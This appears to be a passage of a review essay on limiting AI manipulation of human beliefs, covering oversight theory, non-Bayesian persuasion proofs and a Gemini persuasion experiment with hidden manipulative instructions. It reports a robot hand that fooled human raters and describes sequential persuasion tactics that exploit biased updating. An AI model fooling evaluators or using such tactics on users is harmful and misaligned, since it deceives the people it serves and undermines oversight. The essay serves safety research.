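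A verifier's calculation is easier because it considers the response that suits the sender best. Under that response, the receiver follows any recommendation that leaves her worse off by no more than the permitted amount. The sender's best policy is then the solution to a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

### Models that cover the true one

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a human model for a different purpose, which is to infer what people value from their feedback on an AI system. Feedback can mislead when people misjudge what the system did. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their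 praise as praise for grasping.

In Lang and Forré's model, a person rates what she sees by its features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Each feature adds to the rating according to how strongly she believes it is present and how much she values it. The developer knows the ratings and wants to infer how much she would value what really happened.

Nobody can list all the features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré require only that the developer's model cover the true model of the person. It must be able to reproduce both her ratings and the real worth of each outcome, for any values she might have. They prove that the developer can then infer the real worth from her ratings, provided the model is also complete. A model is complete if any two sets of values in it that produce the same ratings also assign the same worth to the real outcomes.

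A developer's model of an evaluator can include her true model and still be too broad to determine what she values from her ratings. In one example, an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a grid of four squares, but can't see how far up the grid the hand or the button is. She doesn't care if someone rotates or mirrors the scene. The developer's model treats rotated scenes as different but requires them to have equal value. It covers her true model and is complete, so her ratings determine what she values. If the developer drops the equal-value requirement, the model still covers hers, but her ratings no longer determine what she values.

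The theorem doesn't limit how far a message can change a belief. It also assumes that ratings are exact sums and that the developer knows how the person would rate everything she might observe. It is a precise example of what a deliberately loose human model can achieve for a manipulation guarantee, but not a method a developer could apply directly.

### Why limits on single messages may not add up

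If a reader is an ideal Bayesian, a verifier can add up the limits on each message, measured in bits, to get a limit for the whole conversation. But a reader might always move only half the distance, in percentage points, from her current belief to the one that Bayes' rule requires. Each message would then move her less than it would move an ideal Bayesian, so checking messages one at a time would not reveal a problem.

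Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show how a sender can exploit such a person. Suppose she starts at 50%, and a website can prove whether the supplement works. If it doesn't, the website proves this once and stops, which leaves her at 25%. If it does, the website keeps proving it, and she moves to 75%, then 87.5%, and eventually almost to 100%. Her average final belief is close to

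½ × 25% + ½ × 100% = 62.5%

An ideal Bayesian who understood the website's policy would have an average belief of 50%, as would this reader after any single message. The website gains by choosing when to stop sending messages, without telling her anything false.

The same bias can make a judge convict more innocent people when the prosecutor can run repeated investigations. Suppose 25% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts at a 50% probability of guilt. With one investigation, the prosecutor can win at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 50 from an ideal Bayesian. But when an investigation proves a defendant innocent, the biased judge still thinks there is a 12.5% chance that he is guilty. The prosecutor can then run a second investigation that incriminates every guilty person and one innocent person in 49. This adds between one and two convictions, all of innocent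 people, and he can then run a third.

There is still a ceiling. When a defendant is innocent, the judge's expected belief in his guilt can't rise above her initial 25%, so the chance that it ever reaches 50% is at most one half. The prosecutor can therefore convict at most

25 + ½ × 75 = 62.5

defendants in every 100, however many investigations he runs. Azrieli and Das don't show that he can reach this ceiling. But it is above the ideal Bayesian's 50, so a developer can't assume that a judge who underreacts to each message is safer over a whole trial.

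These results depend on when people update. If the judge first combined all the evidence by Bayes' rule and only then moved her belief halfway from her prior to the Bayesian posterior, the prosecutor would gain nothing from extra steps. Azrieli and Das think it more natural for the judge to update after each message, but a verifier would need evidence of which way users update.

### When timing makes no difference

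*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) proves that a sender's best result is the same with one step or several, in every situation, if and only if the person's updating rule is divisible. A rule is divisible if two messages lead to the same belief whether the person processes them together or one after the other. The theorem covers rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in a fixed way for each prior, provided they meet some technical conditions and conclusive proof leads to the same belief whatever the person thought before.

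Grether's rule is divisible exactly when d is 1, whatever the value of c. A person with a d of 1 and a c of 0.5 moves half a bit for each bit of evidence, however the sender divides up the evidence. A verifier can then limit how far she moves over a conversation by limiting the total evidence.

If d is below 1, the prosecutor can gain even from messages that contain no evidence, because each one weakens the judge's initial doubt. The table applies Grether's rule, with c = 1 and d = 0.5, to the judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty.

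| Empty messages before the investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 46 |
| 1 | 87 | 57 |
| 3 | 96 | 66 |
| 5 | 99 | 69 |

Kobayashi considers such extreme results unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. The drift after an empty draw of beads was only three points, but such drifts could add up over a long conversation.

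Even with a d of 1, real people may not update divisibly, since splitting evidence into small pieces can shift their beliefs further. A developer would have to prove the limit for whole conversations, including every order of messages and every point where the system might stop.

### Measuring influence directly

A developer could instead measure how a system affects people, without using a human model. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, the best split between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two supplements to take.

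About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these participants, the instructions called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, the instructions prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and could act on them by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or risking or giving up part of a bonus. The funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed the bonus was at stake.

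| Subject | Gemini told to use manipulative tactics | Gemini given only the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective than the cards on three of four measures | More effective than the cards on the same three |
| Finance | More effective than the cards on three of four measures | More effective than the cards on the same three, but strengthened fewer beliefs than the manipulative version |
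| Health | Reversed more people's opinions than the cards did | Strengthened fewer people's opinions than the cards did |

In the policy conversations, instructing Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly affect how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

The experiment has an important advantage over the proofs because its results don't depend on any theory of how people update. But it compares Gemini with one-sided cards, which may also have influenced people, so even a finding that Gemini had no more influence than the cards would not have shown that it was harmless. The main measures also count how many people moved, not how far, so they can't show whether a system stays within a limit of 10 points. A trial that compared the system with balanced information and measured how much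 each person changed would be closer to what a guarantee needs.

The results also varied by domain and country. Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, 22 showed significant differences. A developer who had tested the system only on British investors would therefore have little basis for a claim about Indian patients. Research ethics also limit what can be tested, since researchers can't deliberately expose participants to serious harm to find out whether a system causes it.

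A trial can miss rare messages even in a setting it covers. Suppose Gemini writes an unusually manipulative message in one conversation in 100,000. A trial with 6,700 conversations, about as many as in these experiments, would have a 6.5% chance of including one. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such messages daily. New instructions from the company running the service could make them more common.

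A proof can cover messages nobody has tested, but only if its assumption about people is true. Developers can test that assumption with experiments. For example, a developer who assumes that the supplement review never raises a reader's belief from 20% to above 60% could recruit sceptical people, vary the wording and continue the conversations for weeks. If people ended above 60% more often than measurement error could explain, the assumption would be false. If nobody did, the assumption would be more credible, but an untested wording could still prove it wrong.
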